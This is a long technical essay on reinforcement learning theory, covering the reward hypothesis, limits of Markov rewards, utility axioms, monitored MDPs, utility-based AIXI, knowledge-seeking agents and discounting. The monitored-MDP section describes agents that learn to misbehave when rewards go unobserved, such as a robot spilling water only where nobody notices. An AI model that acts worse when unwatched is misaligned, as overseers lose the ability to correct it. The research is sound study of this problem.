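Legg and Hutter's last step assumes that one number per cycle can convey any task. Richard Sutton, co-author of the reinforcement learning textbook, proposed this in 2004 as the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling and colleagues point out that if both the hypothesis and this definition are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

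In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues tested the hypothesis with a thought experiment. Alice has to convey a task to Bob, a learning agent, using only rewards. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the possible sequences of states and actions. Bob's world is a finite MDP, and Alice's reward has to be *Markov*, meaning it depends only on the latest step (the current state, the action and the next state). Abel and colleagues found tasks of each kind that no Markov reward can express.

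In one of their examples, a robot moves back and forth between two rooms regardless of what it does, and in each room it presses a red or a green button. Alice accepts either policy that uses different colours in the two rooms. A Markov reward can only give a number to each combination of room and button, so the value of a policy is the sum of a part x from the first room and a part y from the second.

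| Policy | Value | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| red, then green | x(red) + y(green) | yes |
| green, then red | x(green) + y(red) | yes |
| red in both rooms | x(red) + y(red) | no |
| green in both rooms | x(green) + y(green) | no |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as the values of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both be better than both of the others, whatever numbers Alice chooses. Abel and colleagues find the same problem in a grid where the task is to keep moving in any one direction.

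These failures also occur in randomly generated environments. Abel and colleagues generated small ones, most with four states and three actions, and tried 200 random sets of acceptable policies in each setting. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the proportion fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also devised an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists.

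Abel and Ho overstate this result in their informal version, where they claim that every finite environment has a task that no Markov reward can express. The original theorem covers only some environments, and a world with one state and two actions is a simple exception. There, Alice can reward one action, the other, or both equally, which covers every set of acceptable policies.

Abel and colleagues also show that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them, so Alice may need to know which environment Bob will be in. Hutter's model doesn't have this problem because the rule for giving rewards is part of the environment and can differ from one environment to another.

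### Rewards that depend on the whole history

Alice can solve her problem with the two rooms if the reward can depend on an earlier action. She can give a reward of 1 whenever the robot presses a different colour from last time, and 0 otherwise. This is essentially Legg and Hutter's alternating-action environment with rooms added. Hutter's model allows such a reward because each percept may depend on the entire history.

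Bowling and colleagues worked out how far this freedom goes. They start from preferences instead of numbers. Someone compares possible histories of observations and actions, and also lotteries that produce different histories with different probabilities. Four axioms, from the theory of utility that von Neumann and Morgenstern developed, describe what makes such preferences rational:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent. They can't find the two impossible to compare.
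- *Transitivity*: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change which is better. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
- *Continuity*: if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some lottery between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

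Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some function u gives each history a number and the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected number. To turn u into a reward, Bowling and colleagues pay the agent the change in u at every cycle. If hₖ is the history after k cycles, then

rₖ = u(hₖ) − u(hₖ₋₁)

When we add these up, the intermediate terms cancel:

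r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ = u(hₘ) − u(h₀)

Here h₀ is the empty history, which is the same for every policy, so maximising the expected total reward is the same as maximising the expected value of u. For example, suppose a tourist wants to see both a castle and a cathedral, in either order, and gets nothing from seeing just one. Then u is 0 until the tourist has seen both and 1 from then on. The reward is 0 for the first building, 1 for the second and 0 for every later visit. A reward that depended only on the building and not on the history couldn't do this, because it would be the same every time the tourist visited a given building.

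If rewards can depend on the whole history, one number per cycle can therefore express any goal that satisfies the four axioms. Over a fixed lifetime, a single reward is enough, because the environment could give zero until the last cycle and then give u(hₘ). Earlier rewards can still help the agent learn. Abel and colleagues distinguish between using reward to define a task and using it to leave "bread crumbs" that make the task easier to learn, and their results concern only the use of reward to define a task.

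The drawback is that someone has to calculate these rewards. Bowling and colleagues note that the calculation generally requires a complete memory of the history, which may be too much for a limited agent or a limited observer. They therefore add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, which is exactly what a Markov reward needs. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires that this multiply the difference in their value by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, which depends only on the step:

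u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

Preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when the value of a history is the Markov reward for its first step plus γ(t) times the value of the rest. The two-room task violates the fifth axiom, because green is better in the second room after red in the first, and red is better after green. Since γ(t) is never negative, multiplying by it can shrink or remove a preference but can't reverse it.

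### Goals that still don't fit

Some of the tasks in Abel and colleagues' paper can't be expressed by any reward, even one that depends on the whole history. Suppose Alice wants Bob to take one action in his current state and a particular action in another state, but the first action means he never reaches the other state. A policy that differs only in the unreachable state produces the same histories, so no reward can distinguish the two policies. Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks by assuming that a preference between policies depends only on the histories they produce. This is reasonable if a goal is about what happens, but less so if Alice also cares about what Bob would have done.

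Other goals violate one of the four basic axioms, so no function of the history can represent them. For example, a limit on an average can violate independence. Suppose a taxi driver wants to earn as much as possible while expecting at most half a fine a day. Careful driving earns $100 with no fines. Fast driving earns $300 but always brings one fine, which is over the limit, so careful driving is better. Now suppose the driver tosses a coin each morning and stays at home on tails. Driving fast on heads now averages $150 and half a fine a day, which is within the limit, while driving carefully on heads averages only $50. Mixing both options with the same chance of a day at home has reversed the preference, which independence rules out. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for *constrained MDPs*, in which an agent maximises one expected sum subject to limits on others.

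A strict priority breaks continuity. If avoiding a crash always comes before arriving on time, then no gamble between arriving on time and crashing is exactly as good as arriving late and safe, because any chance of a crash, however small, makes the gamble worse. If each outcome were scored with an ordinary number, a small enough chance of a crash would be worth taking. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for agents with such priorities, which have several rewards ranked by importance instead of one. Completeness is also open to question. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to deny that any goals are incomparable. Bowling and colleagues mention the virtues of justice and mercy as a possible example.

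Risk aversion is a more complicated case. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. Its objective is the average total minus a penalty for variance. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. A reward that depends on the history can make this the best behaviour, for instance if it is given only when the total is 1. But such a reward can't reproduce the variance penalty in general. A guaranteed total of 0 and a guaranteed total of 2 both have no variance, while a fair coin toss between them does. With a large penalty, the toss scores worse than either guaranteed total, but the expected value of any function of the history would put the toss between the two.

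*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) proves a similar limit for a broad class of objectives that depend on the whole distribution of total reward. If one of these objectives isn't the expected value of some utility, no redesign of the reward can turn it into ordinary reward maximisation. The paper's method can optimise some of these objectives directly.

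*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) raises another challenge, from biology, arguing that animals' drives violate independence. It accepts that having several drives is not a problem in itself, since a fixed formula can combine, say, hunger and thirst into one number. Its objection is to the form of the drives, which it treats as minimal criteria. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure is enough if every history has to meet the minimum, but if only the average has to meet it, the animal is in the same position as the taxi driver. The paper also cites evidence that individual dopamine neurons encode different errors instead of one common signal. This is weaker evidence against the hypothesis, because a brain could use many internal signals to pursue preferences that a single number can represent.

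Formalisms that can express more goals also tend to make them harder to pursue. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating an objective and found none that was both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. They consider some options generally intractable, including giving an arbitrary number to each entire history. Markov rewards remain popular partly because, as Abel and Ho note, an agent can use them to plan efficiently one step at a time. Abel and Ho leave open which axioms a theory of goals should adopt, and whether it should start from rewards, which are easier to compute with, or from the preferences the rewards express.

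## Could the score be computed from the observations instead?

An agent that could compute its score from its observations would not need a separate reward channel. Whether it can do this depends on three things that are easy to confuse: whether the observations contain the reward, who calculates the reward, and whether the agent sees it. These vary independently. For example, an examiner may mark an exam and never return it, while a student with an answer key can mark their own.

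### One symbol instead of two

A modeller can always move the reward into the observation by making the observation larger. Replace each observation o with the pair o\* = (o, r), and let f be the function that reads off the second half, so that f(o\*) = r. As with the renamed observations earlier, this step can be reversed and changes no probabilities, so every policy has a counterpart that makes the same choices. The totals agree as well:

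f(o\*₁) + … + f(o\*ₘ) = r₁ + … + rₘ

The change leaves the set of policies and the value of each policy the same. Hutter's formula for AIXI can be read this way, since it applies a function to each percept to extract the reward. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, similarly defines a reinforcement-learning agent as one whose observation includes a reward and whose utility for a history is the latest reward in it.

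The agent still needs f, the function that computes the score from its observations. If f were replaced with 1 − f, the agent would receive the same observations but pursue the opposite goal. A separate reward channel fixes one rule for reading the score in all environments. This identifies the score as the quantity to maximize but adds no information to the observations.

Whether the reward can be computed from the observations without enlarging them is a harder question. The answer varies among the worlds described so far.

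| World | What one needs to compute the latest reward |
|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's three temperatures | the latest observation |
| Two Coins Game | the latest guess and the number of heads |
| Legg and Hutter's alternating "up" and "down" | the last two actions and the number of the cycle |
| A slot machine with random payouts and only one possible observation | the reward itself |

A player who knows the rules can keep score unaided in all of these worlds except the slot machine.

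### What seeing the reward is worth

Suppose a prize lies on the left or on the right, with equal odds, and stays there for ten rounds. In each round, the agent guesses a side and earns a reward of 1 if the guess is correct. The observation is always blank.

The agent's first guess is correct half the time. If it sees its reward, 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, it can work out which side the prize is on and get the remaining nine rounds right. The best expected total is therefore 1/2 + 9 = 9.5.

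If the rewards are hidden, nothing the agent receives depends on where the prize is. Each guess is correct with probability 1/2 however the agent chooses it, so the expected total is 10 × 1/2 = 5 for every policy.

The rule for earning rewards is the same in both versions, so the difference of 4.5 is the value of seeing the rewards. Hiding them restricts the agent to policies π(a | h) that ignore every reward in h, and the best of these can't do better than the best policy overall.

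An agent could also give up c points to see a single reward. If it looks in round k, it guesses blindly for k rounds and correctly for the other 10 − k, so its expected score is 10 − k/2 − c. It should therefore look in the first round if c is below 4.5, and otherwise not look at all.

Hiding the rewards doesn't lower the agent's best expected total if the observations carry the same information and the agent knows the rule for computing the rewards from them. If a screen shows the correct side after each guess, the best expected total is 9.5 again. Suppose instead that the screen shows an arrow that points to the correct side only 80% of the time, independently in each round. With the rewards still hidden, the agent should go with the majority of the arrows so far, and its expected total is about 8.7.

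If a player in the Two Coins Game knows that correct guesses win, they are no worse off when the winnings go straight to a bank account they can't check. A player who doesn't know this rule can never learn it, because everything they observe fits both "correct guesses win" and "wrong guesses win".

### When nobody is watching

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) presents a general framework for rewards that an agent can't always see. In its example, a household robot receives feedback from its owner and from sensors around the home. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it receives no penalty, but the spill is just as undesirable.

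A monitored MDP adds a second process, the *monitor*, to an ordinary MDP. The monitor has its own states, such as whether the owner is at home, and its own actions, such as asking for feedback. It can also have its own rewards, such as a penalty for each request. At each step, the environment generates a reward, and the monitor determines whether the agent sees the true number, a distorted one, or the symbol ⊥, which means "unobservable". The agent's goal is to maximise the discounted sum of the true environment rewards, including those it never sees, and the monitor's rewards.

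An agent that mistakes ⊥ for a reward of 0 can choose the wrong plan. In a small example from Parisi and colleagues, an agent moves between places A, B and C and can ask to be monitored without losing reward. Moving from B to A has a reward of −10 and moving back has a reward of +2. A round trip between B and C has rewards of −1 and +1, so the best plan is to repeat that trip for a total of 0 each time. An agent that reads ⊥ as 0 will instead go from B to A unmonitored and ask for monitoring on the way back, recording a total of +2 for a trip whose true total is −8.

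The experiments, on a grid of nine cells, had the same outcome. The goal cell gave a reward of 1, penalty cells gave −10, and each request for monitoring gave −0.2. The best policy was to avoid the penalty cells and never request monitoring. Agents that treated ⊥ as 0 walked through penalty cells with monitoring off and switched it on only where they could see a positive reward. Agents that discarded every step with an unseen reward requested monitoring in every cell, losing 0.2 each time. Both methods settled on these policies in all 100 repetitions.

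Parisi and colleagues argue against replacing the monitor with an ordinary delayed reward, which would arrive when the owner comes home to a wet floor. The spilled water may dry first, or the robot may learn to spill only where nobody will notice. Their framework explicitly separates the monitor from the environment, so the monitor's state never changes the environment's reward. What the robot learns about spilling while the owner is at home therefore still holds when the owner is out.

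"Monitored Markov Decision Processes" proves that some algorithm learns an optimal policy in every monitored MDP with finitely many states and actions that meets three conditions: the agent can get from any combination of environment and monitor states to any other, every environment reward is visible in some recurring situation, and the monitor never shows a false reward. Under these conditions, the agent can estimate each reward from the times it is visible and use that estimate when it is hidden. If the monitor never shows any rewards, no agent can learn the task.

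Even when an agent can observe a reward, it may have to take extra actions to do so. A common way to explore is optimism, which means treating every untried option as though it were as good as possible. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a world with a small coin nearby, a large coin further away, and a button that the agent must press before it can see what coins are worth. An optimistic agent values both coins equally, so it takes the nearer one. It can't see the reward for that coin, so it doesn't correct its estimate and takes the same coin next time. To learn what the coins are worth, the agent has to press the button, even though doing so would waste time if it already knew.

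Later work deals with rewards that stay hidden permanently. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling, 2025) gives the first bound on an agent's performance after a finite amount of experience in this setting, and shows that the agent converges to a minimax-optimal policy even if some rewards are never observable. Such a policy has the best guaranteed result, given what the agent can't find out. In the game with the hidden prize, alternating between left and right guarantees exactly 5, while always guessing left has the same average but may earn nothing. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) studies function approximation, in which an agent estimates values in one situation from its experience in similar ones. This gives the agent some basis for judging actions whose rewards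 it has never seen, though its estimates are less reliable when the situations are less similar.

Hutter's model cannot directly express any of this, because every percept includes the reward. Fitting a monitored MDP into it requires making the displayed symbol part of the observation and defining value using the true rewards, which never enter the history.

### Agents that keep their own score

So far the environment has calculated the reward. The agent could instead calculate the score itself, using a *utility function* U(h), which assigns a number to a complete history h. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, calls such agents observation-utility maximisers. They plan as AIXI does, except that U(h) replaces the sum of rewards. For a ten-round Two Coins Game, U could count the rounds in which the guess matched the number of heads. The environment would then send only the number of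 heads.

Having a utility function of this kind doesn't restrict an agent's behaviour. As Dewey observes, any agent can be written as an observation-utility maximiser. For an agent A, set U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one A would have taken, and U(h) = 0 otherwise. Behaving exactly like A then maximises U. The definition is useful only if someone can specify U without having a complete description of the behaviour they want.

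Dewey also considers agents that don't know which utility function is the right one. Such an agent has a pool of candidates, gives each a probability that depends on the history, and maximises their weighted average. That average is a single number for each history, so the agent is still an observation-utility maximiser. However, a designer may find it much easier to specify the pool and the probabilities than the resulting function.

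A function of the history can't directly refer to anything the agent doesn't observe. In the game with the hidden prize, the history is a list of guesses and blanks, and no function of it counts the correct guesses. Hibbard's proposal is to define utility in two steps. The agent first uses its history h to find the most probable model q of its environment, with shorter models favoured in advance. It then averages a utility over the hidden states z that the model allows:

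u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z), over all hidden state sequences z

With the 80% arrow, for example, the hidden state is the side the prize is on. After one arrow to the left, a guess of "left" has a utility of 0.8, and the agent can calculate this without being told whether the guess was correct.

In Hibbard's example, the environment has three true-or-false variables. The agent sees two of them, and its utility is 1 if its action matches the third. The hidden variable always equals what one of the visible variables was a step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching can match it every time. An agent that stops watching has to extrapolate, and its guesses gradually get worse because the pattern breaks at random in 1% of steps. The agent therefore has a reason to keep watching, although whether this prevents self-deception in general is a separate question.

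The difficulty is specifying u_q before the agent has learned q. Hibbard proposes writing a description, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", which the agent later matches to something in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. Hibbard accepts that this requires some advance knowledge of the environment, and that a designer with none can't define a model-based utility. He adds that relying on rewards also requires significant knowledge, because it assumes that the environment's signal accurately indicates what the agent should do. This seems right to methodical critics of reward as well as to its defenders, because both approaches depend on the designer's knowledge.

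In 2012, Alex Mennen suggested a different construction, a variant of AIXI whose utility function takes two inputs, the program that runs the world and the sequence of the agent's actions. Together these determine everything that happens, whether or not the agent sees it. The agent sums the utilities over all programs that fit its history, weighting each program's utility by 2^(−length), where length is the length of the program. Hibbard's agent, by contrast, uses only the single most probable model. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) cites Mennen's construction among several earlier proposals.

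The game with the hidden prize needs only two programs, one for each side, with equal weights. An agent that guesses left n times out of ten has an expected utility of

½ × n + ½ × (10 − n) = 5

The total is the same as with hidden rewards, for the same reason. The drawback of this generality is that the utility function has to evaluate any program, including accurate models of the world that look nothing like what the designer had in mind.

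### A goal that needs no teacher

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Laurent Orseau objected that AIXI is not fully autonomous, because a teacher has to define its tasks through rewards. He replaced reward with knowledge, so his knowledge-seeking agent's only goal is to explore its world as fully as it can.

In Hibbard's notation, the utility of a history at the end of the agent's lifetime is

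u(h) = −ρ(h)

where ρ(h) is the probability that the agent's initial beliefs gave to the history. The agent tries to end up with a history that it considered improbable. If its candidate worlds are all deterministic programs, ρ(h) is the total weight of the programs that are consistent with h, so making ρ(h) small means ruling out as many programs as possible.

For example, suppose a box has a left button, a right button and a lamp. Each button either always lights the lamp or never does, so there are four possible boxes. The agent considers them equally likely and can press twice. If it presses left twice, two boxes remain and the utility is −1/2. If it presses each button once, only one box remains and the utility is −1/4, so the agent tries both buttons.

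If we add a third button that rolls a die and displays the result, each press of it divides ρ(h) by 6. The left and right buttons divide ρ(h) by 2, and only the first time the agent presses them. The agent will therefore keep rolling the die and never learn how the lamp works. It considers only deterministic worlds, so it treats every roll as new information about which program is running, although most people would say it had learned nothing.

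*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) addresses this with an agent whose candidate worlds may be random. Its utility measures how far the history has shifted its beliefs about which candidate is true. If the die is fair in every candidate, a roll doesn't change the agent's beliefs and is worth 0, while the first press of each lamp button is worth one bit. The paper shows that this agent doesn't count noise as information, avoids inescapable traps, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take.

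The agent gets its score from changes in its own beliefs, so an outsider who wanted to give it the equivalent reward would have to know those beliefs. The agent doesn't need a teacher to supply a number in each cycle, but a designer still chose knowledge as its goal.

### Utilities over endless histories

Wyeth and Hutter bring such proposals together in a general utility-based AIXI. The environment may send only observations, and a utility function u assigns a non-negative number to every possible history. Some histories break off because some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions partway, but the main ideas are easier to follow for histories that go on forever. As in ordinary AIXI, the agent's belief is a mixture of candidate environments that gives simpler ones more weight, and the agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility under that mixture.

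This definition assumes that some policy achieves the highest expected utility, and Wyeth and Hutter give a case where none does. An agent chooses 0 or 1 in each cycle and receives a reward only the first time it chooses 1. If this happens in cycle t, the reward is 1 − 1/t, which is 0.5 in cycle 2, 0.9 in cycle 10, and 0.99 in cycle 100. Waiting one more cycle always earns more, but waiting forever earns 0. Every policy therefore has an expected utility below 1, and there is always another policy that does better.

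An agent can still get as close as it likes to 1. For example, it can get within 0.001 by deciding in advance to act in cycle 1,000. An agent that reconsiders in every cycle and picks the action with better prospects will do much worse, because it will always wait.

To exclude such cases, Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be *continuous*. Take an endless history ω and let hₙ be its first n cycles. Let low(hₙ) be the worst utility still possible after hₙ, and high(hₙ) the best. (Strictly, these are the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound, which no single history may reach.) The function u is continuous if both of these approach the utility of ω itself as n grows:

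low(hₙ) → u(ω) and high(hₙ) → u(ω)

Under this condition, anyone who watches long enough can determine the utility as precisely as they want. If each reward is between 0 and 1 and the reward in cycle k is weighted by 2⁻ᵏ, the sum of the weighted rewards meets the condition, because everything after cycle n can add at most 2⁻ⁿ. The game of waiting doesn't meet it, because totals arbitrarily close to 1 are still possible after any number of zeros. So high(hₙ) stays at 1, even though the utility of waiting forever is 0.

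Discounting gives the agent a best time to act. If the reward in cycle t is weighted by 0.9ᵗ, the agent's utility for acting in cycle t is 0.9ᵗ × (1 − 1/t). This is highest in cycle 4, at about 0.49, and waiting longer lowers it.

Wyeth and Hutter use a property of finite alphabets called compactness to show that continuity guarantees a best policy. There are finitely many actions and percepts, so there are finitely many histories of each length. Continuity then implies that the largest gap between high(h) and low(h), over all histories of length n, shrinks to 0 as n grows. Take a sequence of policies whose expected utilities approach the best conceivable value. Infinitely many of them must agree on what to do in the first cycle, infinitely many of those must also agree on the second, and so on. These agreements define a limiting policy. It matches policies far along the sequence for as many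 cycles as one likes, and later cycles hardly affect the utility, so its expected utility equals the best conceivable value.

If u is continuous, a best policy exists, but continuity isn't necessary. For example, suppose u is 1 if the history contains the action 1, and 0 otherwise. This u isn't continuous, but choosing 1 immediately is still a best policy.

### Turning a utility into rewards

*Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, a forum post about Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, asks whether AIXI and the measure could be restated with utility functions, and perhaps proved equivalent. One commenter said no, because utility functions are defined on states of the world, which the agent can't fully access. However, there is a simple conversion for a continuous utility function that depends only on the history of actions and observations.

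Bowling and colleagues' method, described earlier, pays the agent the change in utility from one cycle to the next. That works for a fixed lifetime, where an unfinished history can have a utility of its own. If only endless histories have utilities, the function low(h) can fill in for the missing ones. In each cycle, pay the agent the rise in the worst utility still possible:

rₖ = low(hₖ) − low(hₖ₋₁)

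These rewards are never negative. Every continuation of hₖ is also a continuation of hₖ₋₁, so the new worst case comes from a smaller set and can't be lower than the old one. The intermediate terms cancel as before, so the first n rewards add up to low(hₙ) − low(h₀). As n grows, low(hₙ) approaches u(ω) by continuity, and the total over all time is

r₁ + r₂ + … = u(ω) − low(h₀)

Here low(h₀) is the lowest utility of any history, so it is the same constant for every policy. Expected total reward and expected utility therefore rank all policies in the same order. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the total reward never exceeds 1, which is the limit Legg and Hutter place on their environments.

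For example, suppose an agent chooses "up" or "down" in each cycle and only the first two choices affect the utility. The utility is 1 if they differ, 1/2 if both are "up" and 0 if both are "down", so low(h₀) is 0.

| First two actions | Worst utility after the first | Worst utility after the second | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up, down | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2, then 1/2 | 1 |
| up, up | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2, then 0 | 1/2 |
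| down, up | 0 | 1 | 0, then 1 | 1 |
| down, down | 0 | 0 | 0, then 0 | 0 |

An initial "up" earns 1/2 straight away because it has already ruled out the worst outcome.

The conversion uses only half of the continuity condition, that low(hₙ) approaches u(ω). The waiting game satisfies this half, because the worst case stays at 0 until the agent acts and then rises to 1 − 1/t. The conversion therefore returns exactly the original rewards, even though no best policy exists. Conversely, the conversion can fail when a best policy exists. Let the utility be 1 if the agent never presses a red button and 0 if it ever does. The best policy is never to press the button, but the agent could always press it later, so the worst case stays at 0 and an agent that follows this policy gets no reward. No other scheme of non-negative rewards can represent this utility either, because the agent would keep any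 reward it received before pressing the button. A scheme that allows negative rewards can, by giving 1 at the start and −1 at the first press.

### Who pays

The conversion assumes that whoever assigns the rewards knows u, remembers the entire history, and can calculate the worst case over infinitely many possible futures. They don't need to know how the environment works, because the worst case covers every continuation that can be written down, however improbable. The same reward rule is therefore correct in every environment.

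If part of the environment computes the reward, that part needs access to all the agent's actions and observations. If the agent computes its own reward, no reward passes between the environment and the agent, and the numbers are only the agent's internal records. The new environment is computable only if the reward calculation is. Approximating u from below isn't enough, because the reward is a difference between two rising estimates, which can fall as well as rise.

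The conversion also does not specify what the agent knows at the start. A utility-based agent has u built in, whereas a reward-based agent that starts with AIXI's usual beliefs considers many possible reward rules and has to learn which one applies. Both agents will have the same best policy if every candidate environment in the mixture uses the same reward rule. The reward-based agent then learns nothing new from its rewards, because it could have calculated them from its history.

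This is no longer true if the utility depends on something hidden. Suppose a payer who can see the prize pays the agent 1 after each correct guess. The payments add up to the right utility, but they also reveal where the prize is, which raises the best expected total from 5 to 9.5. To leave the original problem unchanged, the payer would have to withhold all payment until after the tenth guess.

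## How are the scores of a lifetime added up?

Most of the games so far last a fixed number of rounds, and every reward counts equally. If the game never ends, the rewards may add up to infinity whatever the agent does, and in that case the totals can't be used to compare policies. Another problem is that the environment might stop responding partway through.

### Planning backwards from the end

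Suppose an agent lives for m cycles in an environment μ that it knows. The *value* of a policy after a history h, at the start of cycle k, is the expected sum rₖ + … + rₘ if the agent follows that policy from then on. In a short game, one could find the best policy by comparing the values of all policies, but even three rounds of the Two Coins Game allow 3¹³ deterministic policies, or about 1.6 million. Each policy specifies 13 guesses: one for the first round, one for each of the 3 possible results of the first toss, and one for each of the 9 possible results of the first two tosses.

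Hutter works backwards instead. Let V(h) be the best value the agent can achieve after h, and V(h a) the best value if its next action is a. Then

V(h a) = Σ μ(e | h a) × (r + V(h a e)), over every possible percept e, where r is the reward in e

V(h) = the largest V(h a), over every possible action a

After cycle m no rewards remain, so V is 0. This gives the values for cycle m, which give the values for cycle m − 1, and so on back to the start. The calculation alternates between taking the maximum over actions, which the agent controls, and the average over percepts, which come from the environment.

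The order of the maxima and averages matters because each guess may depend only on earlier tosses. In the earlier game with fake coins, both double-headed or both double-tailed, the best first guess is right half the time and the second is always right, so the best expected total over two rounds is 3/2. If we took both maxima before either average, the player would have to fix both guesses before the game, and the best expected total would be 1. If we took both averages before either maximum, the player would know both tosses before guessing, and the total would be 2.

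The sum also includes all future rewards, not just the next one. Hutter's example is a series of chess games with a reward of 1 for each win and nothing else. An agent that maximises all its future rewards tries to win as many games as it can, as quickly as it can. An agent that maximises only the next reward has no reason to prefer one move over another until it can win immediately. Hutter adds that this second agent would still play very badly if the reward also counted the pieces on the board.

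### Fast learners and slow learners

When a lifetime is finite, its length determines how much patience is worthwhile. Legg and Hutter compare two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every cycle. The other explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles, the fast learner has a total of about 90 and the slow learner has 80 × 0.2 + 20 = 36. Their totals are equal after 640 cycles, and after 1,000 the slow learner leads by 936 to 900.

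If the agents live forever, both totals are infinite. The average reward per cycle would favour the slow learner, but in the long run no finite delay affects it, so an agent that wasted its first million cycles would score just as well. The usual solution is to multiply each reward by a weight and add up the results. The table shows the weight that an agent in cycle k gives to the reward in a present or future cycle t.

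| Method | Weight of the reward in cycle t | How far ahead the agent looks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime m | 1 up to cycle m, then 0 | to cycle m |
| Moving horizon H | 1 for the next H cycles, then 0 | always H cycles |
| Geometric discounting | γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1 | about 1/(1 − γ) cycles |
| Quadratic discounting | 1/t² | roughly as many cycles as it has lived |
| Reward-summable environment | 1 | depends on the environment |

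Geometric discounting is the most common choice and, unlike a fixed lifetime, doesn't require knowing in advance when the agent will stop. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten cycles away is worth about 0.42 now, and the same reward 100 cycles away is worth about 0.004. Legg and Hutter say that this agent won't plan more than about 20 cycles ahead, since 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. This is only a rule of thumb, because although the weights add up to 20, about 36% of that total belongs to rewards 20 or more cycles away.

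If we scale the weights so that a reward of 1 in every cycle adds up to 1, the fast learner scores 0.9 for every γ, and the slow learner scores about 0.2 + 0.8 × γ⁸⁰. With γ = 0.95, the slow learner's score is 0.21. The slow learner scores higher than the fast one if γ is above about 0.9983, which means a horizon of around 600 cycles.

Legg and Hutter object that any fixed horizon is too short for some task. A horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Quadratic discounting removes the need to choose a horizon because the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. At cycle 100, about half of the remaining weight belongs to rewards after cycle 200. Legg and Hutter find this appealing because people of age k rarely seem to plan more than about k years ahead. But quadratic discounting makes a new agent very short-sighted. The first cycle has 61% of the total weight, so at the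 start the slow learner is again worth only about 0.21.

For their measure of intelligence, Legg and Hutter use *reward-summable* environments, whose total reward can never exceed 1. They point out that discounting keeps the sum finite and also expresses a preference about timing. An environment can do both by making its own rewards shrink over time, and the agent can then simply add them up. However, this excludes some environments. One that gives a reward of 0.9 in every cycle doesn't qualify unless someone rescales its rewards, which reintroduces a choice about timing.

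### The playground slide

Legg and Hutter's playground slide is an environment of this kind. At the bottom, the agent can rest or climb. Resting in cycle k earns 2⁻ᵏ⁻⁴, and climbing earns nothing. An agent at the top slides down in the next cycle whatever it does, and sliding in cycle k earns 2⁻ᵏ. If the first action's reward counts as cycle 1, resting forever earns

1/32 + 1/64 + 1/128 + … = 1/16

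and climbing and sliding in turn earns

0 + 1/4 + 0 + 1/16 + 0 + 1/64 + … = 1/3

An agent that compares only the next rewards will rest, because resting earns 1/32 and climbing earns 0. An agent that looks two rewards ahead will climb, because climbing and then sliding earns 1/4 in the first two cycles, while resting twice earns 3/64.

The recursion shows that no other policy does better, even though this game has no last cycle to start from. Each cycle of delay halves the rewards, so if V is the best value at the start, returning to the bottom one cycle later is worth V/2, and two cycles later V/4. V is therefore the larger of 1/32 + V/2 (resting first) and 1/4 + V/4 (climbing first), which gives V = 1/3. Resting once and then playing perfectly would earn only 1/32 + 1/6, or about 0.20.

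The halving is equivalent to geometric discounting with γ = 1/2, so an agent that discounts at this rate would make the same choices if resting always earned 1/16 and sliding always earned 1. With those constant rewards, only an extremely impatient agent, with γ below 1/15, would prefer to stay at the bottom.

### Agents that abandon their plans

A moving horizon can lead an agent to keep making a good plan and never carry it out. Lattimore and Hutter (2013) give an example in *General Time Consistent Discounting* where the agent can take a prize once or keep moving. The prize is 1/2 in cycle 1, 2/3 in cycle 2, 3/4 in cycle 3, and so on, while moving on earns nothing.

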